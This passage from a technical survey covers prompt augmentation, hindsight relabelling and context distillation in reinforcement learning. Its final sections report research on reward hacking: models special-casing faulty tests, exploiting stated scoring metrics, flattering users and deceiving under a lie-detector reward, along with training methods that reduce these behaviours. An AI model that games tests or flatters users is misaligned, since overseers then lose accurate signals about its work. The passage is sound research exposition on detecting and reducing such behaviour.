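To explain why this should help, Lu and colleagues split the gradient for template $k$ into a part that all templates share and a part specific to that template:

$$G_k = G_{\text{shared}} + \xi_k.$$

Training on random templates follows the average of the $G_k$. If the specific parts $\xi_k$ average to zero, only $G_{\text{shared}}$ remains, the part assumed to improve mathematical reasoning.

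The zero-mean assumption holds for any set of gradients if "shared" means their average and "specific" means the deviations from it, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the average gradient mainly improves the model's mathematics. But the average also pushes the model towards using tags, because six of the 13 templates reward tags and none of the others penalizes them. Averaging only reduces that push to about half its strength. It does not reduce the push towards boxing answers at all, because the scorer looks for the final answer in a box under every template.

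Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the cancellation need not be exact, and they found a case where it evidently failed. Templates that included an instruction to check slightly lowered the accuracy of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which already rechecked its work often, and Lu and colleagues removed those templates for that model.

The default template's own part, $\xi_0$, is also more than noise to someone who always uses that template. On the training questions, a small step along the default template's own gradient, $G_0$, raises the reward under that template at least as much as any other small step of the same length. Averaging must therefore help in some other way, such as improving performance on new questions or keeping long training runs stable. Lu and colleagues describe it as a regularizer, a constraint that reduces overfitting. Their single-template runs collapsed after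 roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while the longest run with mixed templates was still improving after 2,000.

The fairest comparison is with DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose clipping limits PrAg-PO also uses. Under the default template, accuracy averaged over all test questions was:

| Model | Number of templates | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 13 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 35 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
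| Qwen3 1.7B | 13 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

These figures are for the checkpoint that scored best on the test questions. Selecting checkpoints this way favors longer runs, which have more to choose from. Still, the gain of 4.7 points on the distilled model is good evidence of transfer. That model's default template was one of 35, so only about 3% of groups trained it directly, although several other templates closely resembled it.

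It is less clear that cancellation caused the gains. When Lu and colleagues removed the format rewards and scored only the final answer, the model mostly wrote free-form solutions, whichever template it was given. Accuracy fell below that of the full method, and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps. If the template-specific parts were only noise, removing the reward for them should have done no harm. The result suggests that PrAg-PO works at least partly through exploration, because the formats make the model write different kinds of solution.

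### Rewritten image prompts

Wang and colleagues measured transfer more directly in PromptRL, their image-generation method, by varying how many images came from the original prompt. For each training prompt, the image model generates eight images. Normally, two come from the original prompt and six from rewrites by a language model, which trains alongside the image model. Each image trains the prompt that produced it.

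In the formulas, the reward also scores each picture against its own prompt, but in practice this may depend on the scorer. GenEval, one of the training benchmarks, checks pictures for specified objects, colors and positions. A rewrite does not come with such a specification, so the code probably uses the one from the original prompt. PickScore, which predicts how much people would like a picture for a given text, could use either prompt. The reward also includes a point for formatting the rewrite correctly, so part of the image model's advantage does not depend on the picture.

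Wang and colleagues measured GenEval scores on the original prompts, with no rewriting at test time:

| Training | Overall score | Positions of objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| No originals among the eight pictures | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| One original | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Two originals | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Four originals | 0.92 | 0.93 |

In the run with no originals, the whole gain from 0.66 to 0.83 is transfer, and it equals about 60% of the gain with two originals. Transfer was weaker for instructions about position, such as placing one object to the left of another, where the share was about 40%.

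Including one picture from the original prompt was worse than including none. Wang and colleagues explain that the language model soon finds rewrites that suit the image model better, so the one picture from the original prompt keeps getting a negative advantage. With pass-or-fail rewards, if that picture failed and the other seven succeeded, its advantage would be −2.65. The update would make the failed picture less likely under the user's prompt without giving the model a better example to learn from. With two pictures from the original prompt, one can be good and the other bad. So if the baseline still pools several prompts, updating each sample under its own prompt does not remove every mismatch. SAGE avoids this by keeping each group to one prompt.

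The same paper shows that learning can transfer poorly when training never varies the wording. Flow-GRPO, an image model trained with fixed prompts, scored 0.92 on the original GenEval prompts and 0.81 on paraphrases. Stable Diffusion 3, without such training, scored 0.58 on the originals and 0.63 on paraphrases. If Stable Diffusion 3 is a fair stand-in for Flow-GRPO's starting point, training added 0.34 on the original wording and 0.18 on paraphrases, about half as much. In the abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Wang and colleagues say that such models memorize their training phrasings.

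Part of the drop may come from paraphrases that lose a detail, such as the number of objects. These limit what any model can score, which lowers a strong model's score more than a weak one's. But this would not explain all of PromptRL's sensitivity to wording. It scored 0.97 with its own rewriter, 0.94 with no rewriter, and 0.88 with another language model as the rewriter. Training on varied prompts had adapted the image model to one rewriter's style more than it had reduced the model's sensitivity to wording.

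When the user's prompt went straight to the image model, the score was 0.94, compared with 0.93 for ordinary training of the image model with twice as many rollouts. The advantage was larger for rendering text, where accuracy without a rewriter was 0.97 against 0.93.

### Noise in training and in use

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, a different group from the one behind EDEN, use embedding noise to keep image models from producing near-identical pictures after reinforcement learning. At each denoising step $t$, which runs from 1 down to 0, they replace the prompt's embedding $e$ with

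$$\tilde e_t = \sqrt{w(t)}\,e + \kappa\sqrt{1-w(t)}\,n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal N(0,I),$$

and then restore the original mean and spread. The noise scale $\kappa$ is 0.05. The weight $w$ rises from 0 at $t=1$ to 1 at $t=0.4$, after which the embedding is clean. The noise can therefore change the overall composition, which forms early, while the later steps fill in details from the exact prompt.

The reward, $r(\text{image}, c)$, scores the image against the user's prompt, $c$. Liu and colleagues do not specify which embedding the update uses, and their formula conditions on $c$ without mentioning the noise. The method belongs with SAGE and PromptRL if the trainer keeps the noisy embedding, and with EDEN if it restores the clean one. The clipping range of 0.0001 at least rules out a ratio with the clean prompt in the numerator and the noisy one in the denominator, because such a ratio would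 usually start outside that range.

One experiment compared prompt noise in training only, in testing only, in both and in neither, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the reward. Training with noise increased diversity by 3% to 15%, depending on the measure, at a similar reward, and increased the reward by 11% at similar diversity. The benefit persisted when the test prompts were clean. Adding comparable noise only at test time made no noticeable difference.

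This is what the bet on generalization predicts, at least for small changes to the embedding. Noise at test time can still have an effect. CADS, an existing method that perturbs the prompt only while generating, raised the untrained model's diversity from 0.748 to 0.781 on one measure, though the reward fell from 0.265 to 0.232. But noise at test time comes too late to change which pictures the model learns from, as noise in training does, and only disturbs a model that has already narrowed its output.

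### When different prompts call for the same answers

Training on varied inputs is an old technique in image recognition, where it is called data augmentation. A trainer mirrors a photograph of a cat and keeps the label "cat", because the mirror image still shows a cat. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down and keeping the label would teach the model a mistake, because the digit now looks like a 9. Each augmentation assumes that the right answer is invariant, meaning that it stays the same when the input is changed in that way.

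Prompt augmentation makes this assumption about requests. The assumption is safest for a plain restatement such as "shut the microwave", and less safe for the instruction to push the door, which rules out hooking the handle. A hint for a math problem doesn't change the correct final answer, but the best reasoning may differ because the hint already supplies some of it.

The training objective is an average over whatever prompts the trainer samples,

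$$J_{\text{aug}} = \alpha J_p + (1-\alpha)J_q,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of training on the user's prompt. If the same behavior is best under both prompts, improving the average and improving the user's result lead to the same place. Otherwise, the average can favor something the user likes less.

Suppose a user requests "a dog on a beach" and the prompt is rewritten as "an oil painting of a dog on a beach". The reward measures how well each picture matches the prompt that produced it. A photograph scores 1 on the user's prompt and 0.2 on the rewrite, while a painting scores 0.6 on the user's prompt and 1 on the rewrite. Suppose also that the model cannot tell the prompts apart and must choose one style for both. If a quarter of the samples come from the user's prompt, as in PromptRL, photographs average 0.4 and paintings average 0.9. Training then favors paintings, and the score on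 the user's prompt is 0.6. Training favors photographs only if more than two thirds of the samples come from the user's prompt.

A more flexible model can produce paintings for the rewritten prompt and photographs for the user's, which gives each prompt its best result. But training must include the user's prompt, because a model that completely separates the two prompts would otherwise learn nothing about the user's. The view works only if the model treats prompts alike when they call for the same behavior and separately when they do not, and the formula for the average does not guarantee this.

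Judging every picture by the user's prompt would remove the conflict over style, since photographs would earn higher rewards under both prompts. But the update would still use the rewritten prompt, so the model would learn to ignore the words "oil painting" in it. In much the same way, PrAg-PO's models came to ignore their templates once Lu and colleagues stopped rewarding the format.

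## The view that the request should be rewritten to fit the sample

When a robot arm told to close the microwave picks up a mug instead, the rollout gets no reward. But the same movements would be a correct response to "pick up the mug". Relabelling attaches that request to the rollout and trains the model on the pair as a success.

An exploratory prompt changes the request before the rollout, and relabelling changes it afterwards, so Agrawal and colleagues describe the best-known relabelling method and their own use of hints as mirror images. When an exploratory rollout succeeds, relabelling it with the user's request produces the same training pair as an uncorrected update. *CoachSI* (2026) does this with a robot that a coach guides through a task with a series of instructions. The trainer keeps the rollouts that complete the task and replaces every coaching instruction with the original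 task instruction, although it uses the resulting pairs only to train the part of the model that predicts video. Relabelling produces different pairs from an uncorrected update when a rollout fails the user's request but fulfils another one.

### Replaying a failure under another goal

The modern form of the idea comes from Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They compare it to learning from a hockey shot that passes to the right of the net: the same shot would have scored if the net had stood further right. Their method, HER, trains an agent that receives a goal as part of its input. After each episode, the trainer:

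1. stores every step with the original goal and its reward;
2. stores copies of the steps under a goal that the episode did reach, such as its final state, and recomputes the rewards;
3. trains the agent on a mixture of both.

Their simplest test is a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target. Suppose the row starts at 0000, the target is 1111, and the agent flips the first bit and then the third, ending at 1010. Every reward is −1, so the episode doesn't show what success looks like. If the goal is changed to 1010, however, the last flip completes the task. After enough such examples, a network can learn the general rule of flipping the bits that differ from the goal, and can then reach goals it has never reached before. The agent solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. A 50-bit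 row has about $10^{15}$ possible states.

HER needs an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen. Here the algorithm is Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a,g)$, the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. If the action leads to state $s'$, the training target is

$$r(s',g) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g),$$

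where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Swapping $g$ for another goal changes the reward, which the trainer can recompute, and the best next action, which the network supplies. It does not change $s'$. The goal influences which bit the agent chooses to flip, but the chosen bit flips whatever the goal was.

The relabelled steps are still off-policy, because an agent aiming for 1010 might have acted differently. Q-learning can still use them, since its target does not depend on how likely the agent was to choose the recorded action. A policy gradient does depend on that probability, so training it on a new goal $g'$ requires importance weights, which divide the action's probability under $g'$ by its probability under the original goal. The exact correction, from *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), multiplies these ratios for the current step and all earlier ones. It worked well on rows of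 16 bits.

Weighting by the product of the per-step ratios ran into the curse of horizon on a robot. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, found that the median product was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$ and that a tenth of the weights made up 68.7% of the total. Training with these weights did worse than plain GRPO, even after self-normalization. The researchers settled for the ratio at each single step, which had a median of 0.94 but ignores how the change of instruction affects the earlier steps.

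### Hindsight bias

A goal does not affect what happens after an action, but a goal chosen in hindsight depends on what happened. This dependence matters when outcomes are partly random.

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup to the kitchen. A shortcut across a wet floor gets it there 25% of the time and leaves it stuck otherwise. The trainer stores each attempt once under the original request and four times under a request for the place the robot actually reached. After 100 attempts at the shortcut, the data for "go to the kitchen" are:

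| Source | Arrived | Stuck | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| Relabelled copies | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Together | 125 | 75 | 62.5% |

The stuck attempts also have 300 relabelled copies, but those count as successes at "go to the wet floor". Suppose a longer route always reaches the kitchen, but the delay halves the value of arriving. The long route is then worth 0.5 and the shortcut 0.25. The shortcut's estimated value from the data is 0.625, however, so the robot learns to take the shortcut.

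The example follows one in *USHER* (Schramm, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which calls this survivorship bias and describes its effect as a tendency to "run red lights". *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) gives an extreme case by adding an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. HER records a success at reaching whichever state the agent lands in, so the agent learns to choose that action every time. The paper also proves that HER is unbiased when the environment is deterministic and every goal is reachable, because an action that worked once will then always work from the same state.

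Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, instead attribute the bias to relabelling's assumption that the policy would choose the same action under the new goal, which makes the replayed episode look more likely than it is. But Q-learning can already handle this off-policy mismatch, at least in principle. Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, separate off-policy bias from hindsight bias by studying it in deterministic environments, where random outcomes cannot cause hindsight bias. To correct the bias, *ARCHER* gives relabelled steps larger rewards than real ones. This sped up learning on two simulated robot tasks, but it would not help the robot with the cup, because it would further raise the estimated value of the shortcut.

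Schramm and colleagues correct the bias with importance weights. Let $f(g \mid s,a)$ be the probability that hindsight will pick the goal $g$ after action $a$, and let $f(g \mid s')$ be the same probability once the next state is known. If a share $\alpha$ of the entries for a goal had that goal independently of the outcome, the weight, in simplified notation, is

$$W = \frac{f(g \mid s,a)}{\alpha f(g \mid s,a) + (1-\alpha) f(g \mid s')}.$$

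Half the kitchen entries kept their original request, so $\alpha = 0.5$. An arrival gets a weight of $0.25/0.625 = 0.4$ and a stuck attempt gets $0.25/0.125 = 2$. The 125 arrivals then count as 50 and the 75 stuck attempts as 150, which restores the true arrival rate of 25%. If every goal were chosen in hindsight, the kitchen data would contain no stuck attempts and no weight could restore them, so the method needs some goals chosen without regard to the outcome.

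In practice, the trainer has to estimate these probabilities. Schramm and colleagues do this by adding a second output to the network that estimates $Q$. To keep the variance down, they limit the weights to between $1/(1+c)$ and $1+c$. They got the best performance with $c$ at about 0.3. At that setting, the estimate for the shortcut would be 49.7%, just low enough for the robot to prefer the long route. With $c = 1$, it would be 29.4%.

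A language model that only writes text works in a deterministic environment, but facts it does not know can have the same effect as chance. Suppose a web agent has to book a hotel for under \$100, takes the first search result without checking the price, and pays \$140. If the trainer relabels the request as "book a hotel for under \$150", the attempt counts as a success, and the agent learns to book without checking the price, even though it stayed under \$150 only by luck.

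### Choosing the new request

A row of bits ends in exactly one state, but a robot arm that lifts a mug fulfils many requests at once, such as picking up the mug, touching an object and leaving the microwave intact. A trainer who always chose the request with the highest reward would tend to pick the easiest one.

Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, treat the choice as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behavior what task an agent was trying to do. For a rollout $y$, the probability of each candidate request is

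$$P(g \mid y) \propto P(g)\,\exp\big(R(y,g) - \log Z(g)\big).$$

$P(g)$ is how common the request is, and $Z(g)$ is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all possible rollouts, so it is large when a request is easy. Suppose two requests are equally common. A rollout gets a reward of 3 for "touch an object", which has $\log Z = 3$ because nearly any movement fulfils it. The same rollout gets a reward of 2 for "pick up the mug", which has $\log Z = 0.5$. The formula gives "pick up the mug" a probability of 82%. Without $Z$, "touch an object" would have a probability of 73%. HER is the special case in which a rollout gets a reward of minus infinity for every goal except the state it ended in.

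In *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020) propose an approximation that takes less compute. They draw candidate tasks at random from those the agent will face, then pick the one on which the rollout beats the largest share of earlier rollouts. This doesn't favor easy tasks, since the earlier rollouts did well on them too.

### Recombining independent parts

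Relabelling keeps the physical event in a recording and pairs it with a new request. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) recombines other parts of recordings too. Given two recordings of a two-armed robot, for instance, the method can combine the left arm's movement from one with the right arm's movement from the other.

The new recording is valid only if the parts do not affect each other. The arms must be too far apart to touch in both originals and in the combination. In general, the parts must have no causal connection within some region of possible states, and both original transitions and the combined one must lie in that region. Two billiard balls that rolled freely in separate recordings cannot be combined if they would collide in the new one. When the condition holds, $n$ recordings with $m$ independent parts yield $n^m$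 combinations, so ten recordings of two separate arms yield 100.

The same condition can rule out changing a request. Suppose the hotel agent offers the \$140 room and the user replies that it is too expensive. If the trainer then changes the opening request to "under \$150", the reply no longer makes sense, because it depended on the original request. Pitis and colleagues also note that choosing a goal from a recording's own future can make independent parts dependent, which introduces hindsight bias.

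Training every goal on every recording avoids that choice. All 75 stuck attempts would then count as failures to reach the kitchen, and the estimate would be the correct 25%. Copying each recording for every goal is usually too slow, so Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, built a network that outputs the values of all goals in one pass. With 512 goals in a survival game, training was 34% slower than with one goal per step and 264 times as fast as with copies.

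However, the network had to process each state before the relevant goal was specified, and it did worse on some easy goals. Matthews and colleagues fixed this by training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside it. Their method also needs a finite list of goals and a way to score each one, which open-ended requests to a language model do not provide.

### Relabelling written instructions

When goals are sentences, a person or a program has to write the new one. In *HIGhER*, Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) trained an instruction generator on an agent's own successful episodes in a simple grid world. Large language models can now write instructions without a specially trained generator or a fixed set to choose from, as in *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025).

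For arithmetic, *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) proposes changing the target in the prompt to the result the model reached. This makes sense for a puzzle such as "make 24 from these four numbers", where a failed attempt may be a valid solution for 26. Relabelling would be a mistake for "what is 17 × 24?", which has only one right answer. *RELACE* (2026) instead uses relabelling to estimate which actions deserve credit. It adds the final outcome to the prompt and measures how much this changes the probability of each action the agent took.

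Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, work with requests with several constraints. If a model is asked for two paragraphs in capital letters and writes them in ordinary type, the researchers delete the requirement for capitals and give the answer a reward of 1. They also keep the original request with the same answer, at a reward of 0. Training makes the answer more likely when the request doesn't mention capitals and less likely when it does, which teaches the model what difference the deleted words make.

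They tested three small models on seven benchmarks whose instructions nobody had relabelled. The averages over the seven are:

| Model | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.8 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.5 | 57.5 | 58.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.2 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 69.0 |

The comparison with partial credit is the most informative, because both methods extract something from an answer that meets only some of the constraints.

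*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels recordings of web agents' failures. An agent that compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price cap has still made a sound comparison, so one language model writes a request that the recording fulfils and a second model checks it. Human raters judged 97.1% of a sample of the accepted requests valid. On 200 held-out tasks, a 7B model scored 17.8% when trained only on successes and 26.5% with the full method. Attaching random requests to the failures still gave 20.4%, so part of the gain did not depend on the match between request and recording.

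### Requests that users make

Relabelling can teach a model to follow instructions in general, but the instructions come from whatever the model happened to do. Xu and colleagues' work with robots most directly tests whether this helps with the user's own request.

When a group of eight rollouts scores poorly, the trainer picks one failed rollout, and a model that can interpret video either writes an instruction that matches what the arm did or labels the rollout as showing nothing of interest. The video model then scores all eight rollouts against the new instruction, which also limits hindsight bias. If eight robots took the wet shortcut and the one picked had reached the kitchen, the relabelled group would have an expected success rate of 34%, compared with 100% if each rollout had its own label.

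For "close the microwave", the new instructions included "Put the mug inside the microwave", which has little to do with the user's request, and "Pull the microwave door open", which is its opposite. Training with them still raised success on the original request from zero to 60% in 60 steps, while plain GRPO stayed at zero. On a different task with a physical robot, the method reached 56% success after 160 rollouts, compared with 22% for GRPO. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups and changed nothing else, success at closing the microwave fell from 94% to zero. They suggest that the model reuses what it learns about the microwave and its door.

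But they also trained on the original request throughout. Once relabelling had produced a few successes, the model could have kept improving through ordinary updates, so we cannot tell from the result how much it would have learned from relabelled requests alone.

Ding found that the relabelled requests covered 14 of 18 types of task, compared with 11 for the successful recordings, and that three types appeared only after relabelling. The relabelled requests' distribution also differed noticeably from that of the original requests, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.31, where zero means identical. Ding counts this as useful variety, but for a user whose requests resemble the original ones, it also means that some of the training went to other tasks.

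In Eysenbach and colleagues' formula, $P(g)$ should favor common requests, but only among those that the rollout fulfils to some degree. They prove that relabelling brings the combined distribution of requests and rollouts closer to the ideal, but the mix of requests alone can still get worse. If the original requests already matched what users ask, any change in their proportions makes the match worse.

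Some failures cannot be usefully relabelled. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem seldom solves another problem that anyone would pose. A rollout that cheats fulfils a request to cheat, but few users want that. Relabelling is more promising for requests with several parts. If a user asks for two paragraphs in capitals, one sample may have two paragraphs and another may be in capitals, so the model can learn each part separately. However, it must then combine them without having seen an example that does both. If no sample is in capitals, removing that requirement from the request will not teach the model to write in capitals.

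## The view that a sample carries over the request that produced it

Suppose a trainer asks an image model for "an oil painting of a dog on a beach", keeps the pictures that show a dog on a beach, and trains the model to produce them in response to "a dog on a beach". Every picture fulfils the user's request but is also an oil painting. The filter checks only for a dog on a beach, so it does not remove the style, and the model learns to produce oil paintings for a request that did not mention them.

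Text can also reflect its prompt in less visible ways. A language model usually writes out some reasoning before it answers, and if the reward depends only on the final answer, reasoning shaped by the prompt goes unpenalized. On this view, a rollout is partly a record of the request that produced it, and training on it makes the model behave somewhat as if that request were still there.

### Context distillation

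Sometimes that is the whole purpose. In context distillation, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it, one language model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees an extra prompt $c$ and the student does not. Training brings the student's answers closer to the teacher's, for instance by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

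The trainer can sample answers with $c$ in the context and make them more probable without it. This is the uncorrected update with a reward of 1 for every rollout and no baseline. A company can use it to train the effects of a long safety prompt into the weights instead of sending the prompt with every conversation.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) combines context distillation with on-policy distillation, so the student writes the training text instead of the teacher, and the teacher supplies the probabilities to imitate. The context then reaches the student only through those probabilities.

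Filtering the teacher's answers changes what the student imitates from $q$ to $q$ restricted to its successes. If $F$ is some feature of a rollout, such as a style or a line of reasoning, its share among the successes is

$$q_S(F) = q(F)\,\frac{\Pr(\text{success} \mid F)}{\Pr(\text{success})}.$$

The filter makes a feature rarer only to the extent that rollouts with the feature fail more often, so a feature unrelated to success stays as common as it was before filtering.

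### Honest answers that increased hacking

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether this can happen with reward hacking, a behavior the filter is supposed to remove. Reward hacking here means writing code to satisfy a faulty test instead of solving the problem. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, short programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special case that returned the wrong value for that input.

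The training data came from three steps:

1. The model answered under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, or it would not be rewarded. It hacked in 28% of its answers.
2. The researchers drew ten answers per problem and selected ones that did not hack. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers removed any remaining hacks. This left 146 examples.
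3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the system prompt.

After training on honest answers, the model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind if the researchers had removed the system prompt during training, and less often if they had left it in place.

The answers were honest, but much of the reasoning was about the tests. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the model mentions a test case in half of the reasoning traces, states an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and points out that a test is wrong in 20%. In one trace, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model notices the error, considers adding a condition to work around it, and then writes the correct function. Most traces are less suspicious. The researchers drew ten at random and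 judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

A hypothetical example shows how training on honest samples can increase hacking. Suppose that with the system prompt, the model reasons about the tests in 60% of its answers, and hacks in 40% of those and 10% of the others. Its hack rate is then 28%, as observed, and half of its honest answers contain reasoning about the tests, close to what the researchers found. Suppose also that without the prompt, only 10% of answers contain such reasoning, so the hack rate is 13%. If training raised the share of answers with such reasoning to 50% and changed nothing else, the hack rate would rise to 25%.

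Because every training example ends in honest code, training also lowers the chance that either kind of reasoning ends in a hack. That chance would have to fall by roughly half to bring the hacking rate back down to 13%. A model that reproduced the training data perfectly would never hack. The increase therefore depends on incomplete learning, in which the model learns the reasoning faster than it learns to end with honest code, and much longer training might reverse it.

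This trade-off is also consistent with the results when Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training, hacked less. A model that already reasons about tests in most of its answers can learn little more of that bad habit, but it still learns restraint. For every model, though, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

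With only 146 examples, a few mislabelled hacks could matter. The judge missed two or three, which the researchers found by reading the data and searching for telltale words. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model chose between a special-cased solution and a general one, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was a hack.

Filtering may also change the mix of problems. If the problems on which the model hacks most often drop out, those that remain may be ones where it talks about hacking but has little opportunity to do it. Drawing ten answers per problem limits this, because even a problem on which the model hacks 90% of the time has a 65% chance of yielding at least one honest answer. A larger limitation is that all the evidence comes from one type of programming task.

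Azarbal and colleagues also found that their model hacked nearly as much as one trained entirely on hacks with the system prompt left in. But that second model may have hacked less than it otherwise would have, because leaving a request for hacks in the training prompt can keep hacking from spreading to other prompts. Training on hacks with the system prompt removed produced the most hacking.

### The words and the computation behind them

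The experiment could support the claim that training reinforces the reasoning the model wrote down, or the claim that it reinforces the hidden computation that produced that reasoning. The hidden computation includes any effects the prompt had inside the model that don't show in the text. Turner, who suggested the experiment, counts the result as a success for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it.

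The update rule directly supports only the first claim. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ contains the rollout $y$ and the user's prompt $x$, but not the exploratory prompt $z$. It moves the weights to make $y$ more likely after $x$. This may strengthen the computation that produced $y$ after $z$, or a different one that produces the same text.

Evidence for hidden carry-over comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that do not mention it. In the usual procedure, as *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes it, a teacher model with the system prompt "You love cats" writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove anything that refers to the trait, then fine-tune a copy of the original model on 10,000 of these examples without the system prompt. Afterwards, the copy is more likely to name the cat as its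 favorite animal, even though the examples contain no readable reasoning about cats for training to reinforce.

Researchers disagree about the cause. In the paper's explanation, the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a direction that induces a trait when added to a model's internal activations, and the student learns to reproduce its effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) instead attributes the phenomenon to the fine-tuning method, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect is also inconsistent. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), one 7B model picked up a preference for only some of the animals tested, although a more sensitive test made the effect more consistent.

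In the hacking experiment, the best available clue is that the effect also appeared in other models. Hidden traits usually pass between copies of the same model, so the readable text probably caused at least part of the effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so hidden traits may also have contributed.

A cleaner test would be to remove the reasoning and train on the code alone. If hacking still rose, the honest code would have to carry the prompt's influence. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that both this test and one with paraphrased reasoning would be valuable, but their results include neither.

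### Imitation and group baselines

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which only imitates. GRPO also learns from failures, and this can reverse the result.

Suppose the model first decides whether to reason about the tests, and that this decision has a logit of its own. Let $F$ be the event that it does. With perfect labels, the reward $r$ is 1 for honest code and 0 for a hack, and the expected push on the logit under the user's prompt is

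$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[(r(y)-b)\,(\mathbf{1}_F(y) - p(F))\big].$$

With the made-up numbers above and no baseline, this is $0.72 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = +0.288$, so the model learns to reason about tests. With the mean reward of 0.72 as the baseline, it becomes the covariance between the reward and the feature, $0.6 \times (0.6 - 0.72) = -0.072$. The model learns to reason about tests less often, because that reasoning is more common among the hacks than among the honest answers.

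A group baseline also stops the model from learning habits unrelated to success, as long as all the rollouts in the group come from the same prompt. Suppose the exploratory prompt makes every rollout use a certain phrase, and two of four attempts succeed. The phrase is equally common in successes and failures, so it gets no push. If the trainer pools these attempts with four failures from the user's own prompt, rollouts with the phrase succeed 50% of the time, against a group average of 25%. After division by the standard deviation, the phrase gets a push of +0.29, and the model learns to use it although it doesn't help.

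EDEN pools its rollouts in this way. An instruction written in words could carry over, but EDEN uses noisy embeddings, which contain no readable instruction. Shared weights complicate these calculations because an update to one kind of reasoning can also change others.

### Carrying over a better request

If a prompt that encourages hacking leaves a trace, then a prompt that discourages it should too. In October 2025, Azarbal and a larger team tried to put this to use. They call the general procedure recontextualization, because the trainer generates a response in one context and trains on it in another. For the constructive version, they proceed as follows:

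1. The model answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehavior, such as "be honest to the user".
2. The usual reward scores the answers, including any flaws that might reward the misbehavior.
3. The trainer updates the model under a prompt that is more permissive, either a neutral one or one that asks for the misbehavior.

The model then practises behaving well under a prompt that permits misbehavior. If it does misbehave, the update at least does not reinforce misbehavior in response to a prompt that forbade it.

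The team tested recontextualization on several tasks with faulty rewards. In one, users told the model how they would score its work, for example by counting keywords, and the reward followed that measure instead of quality. GPT-4.1-mini exploited the measure more after ordinary training than before it, but less after recontextualization. A general pair of prompts about overfitting to the evaluation worked better than a pair that described the specific exploit, so a trainer may not have to predict exactly how a model will cheat. Recontextualization also reduced special-casing in a programming task with a wrong test. In a third task, where the reward favored flattery, it made the answers less sycophantic and kept their quality about the same.

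The team also found less deception after recontextualization in a GRPO experiment whose reward came partly from an imperfect lie detector, but the explanation was partly mechanical. The probability ratio in the update often started outside the clipping limits, so many samples contributed nothing and the model stayed closer to its starting point. Results were comparable when the team used random prompts for the contrast or produced a similar spread of ratios in ordinary training. The content of the prompts therefore cannot fully explain the reduction in deception. This problem does not affect the supervised experiments, which used no clipped ratio.

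Importance weights would remove the bias that carries the generating prompt over, and the team now recommends leaving them out. A trainer who uses the bias to instil honesty has no reason to correct it, unlike one who only wanted more varied samples.

The models lost some ability to follow instructions. On a benchmark of precise, checkable instructions, the model from the flattery task scored about 2% lower than after ordinary training, and GPT-4.1-mini also improved less or got slightly worse. A broad knowledge test showed no consistent decline. Some loss in instruction following is expected, because the training repeatedly pairs prompts that request a hack with answers that do not contain one. The models also became harder to make misbehave on request, which is usually welcome but can be inconvenient for a developer who wants to test a system with deliberate cheating.

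### Asking for the fault in advance

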